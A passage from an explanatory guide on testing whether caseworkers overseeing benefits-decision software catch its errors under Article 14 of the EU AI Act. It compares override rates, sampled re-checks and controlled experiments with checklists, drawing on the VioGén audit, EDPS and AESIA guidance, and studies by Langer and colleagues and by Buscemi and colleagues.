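| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful decisions that go out | 1 | 36 |

An auditor with only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart. A third office could also reach 2% by cancelling four correct refusals and missing every wrong one. An audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were really exercising their own judgement, and the figure can do little more than raise that question.

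To tell office A from office B, someone has to re-examine decisions that caseworkers confirmed. About 18% of office B's confirmed decisions are wrong, compared with 0.5% of office A's. The second check must be more thorough than the first, or it will miss the same errors. The four caseworkers have 320 minutes a day left after the adverse decisions, enough for ten checks of about half an hour each, ideally by a colleague who did not handle the case. In a five-day week of 50 checks, office B could expect to find about nine wrongful decisions, and office A probably none. This would use all the spare time, so the office might do it for one week every few months.

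### Comparing results with and without the reviewer

A caseworker's detection rate can overstate how much good she does, because she may also change decisions that were right. If she corrects 11 of 16 wrong proposals but wrongly cancels four correct ones, the number of wrong decisions falls from 16 to nine rather than five. The office should count the four new errors separately, because they cost public money instead of leaving a claimant without it.

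AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. With that record, the office can compare the software alone with the software plus a caseworker on the same cases. The office also needs to know the right answers, so experienced staff have to investigate a sample of cases fully, including those where nobody changed the proposed action.

The office can't tell from the record how caseworkers would have decided without the software. To find out, it could copy the design of the hiring and lending experiment and give closed cases to three groups: one working without the software, one seeing its proposal first, and one seeing the proposal only after entering their own total. Closed cases are preferable because a test on live ones would mean withholding a review from real claimants. If the third group did no better than the second, hiding the proposal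 at first would not be worth the extra effort.

### Checklists or experiments?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training on automation bias. An audit of this kind costs little, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch nothing. Someone could also keep adding items to the checklist indefinitely, about skills, working hours or screen design.

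An organisation can run an experiment to measure whether its overseers detect and correct bad outputs. This gives much better evidence than a checklist, but it takes time, money and people who know how to run such studies. The result may not hold in another office, or in the same office after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. They leave the details to future work and standards bodies.

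Current methods tend to use checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks and labels each as a control, which looks at processes and safeguards, or a test, which produces empirical evidence. All seven checks under human oversight are controls, including one to confirm that an operator can take over the system at any time. By contrast, the checks for technical robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks.

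The EDPS checklist falls somewhere in between. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and warns that it is not a formal compliance tool. Many of its items involve measurements, including error detection, override frequency, reaction times and how often operators disagree with one another. It also calls for regular sampling of decision logs, for example 10% of them, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. But an office could tick "error detection rate" because it measures the rate, even if its operators detect only 10% of errors.

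The benefits office could sensibly use a checklist for anything an auditor can see directly, such as the rota, the cancel button and the rule for unanswered cases. It should use experiments to test whether caseworkers catch errors, because no document can establish that. It should repeat both after any update that changes how the software fails, since caseworkers who have learned to look for misread bonuses may not look for new kinds of error.

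These tests could also matter in a legal dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Experts would have to look for patterns, such as timestamps showing that a caseworker regularly confirmed refusals too quickly to have read the files. A payslip is usually enough to establish someone's income, but people may disagree on the right answer to some other questions, such as whether a selection was fair.

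The AI Act does not set a detection rate that overseers must reach, so the office has to choose one. To keep to the earlier limit of five wrongful adverse decisions a day, its caseworkers must catch at least 11 of the software's 16 wrongful adverse proposals a day, or about 69%. The office should write this figure down before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. If the caseworkers catch only half in the test, the office will have to give them more time or better information, or reduce the software's wrongful adverse proposals to ten a day.
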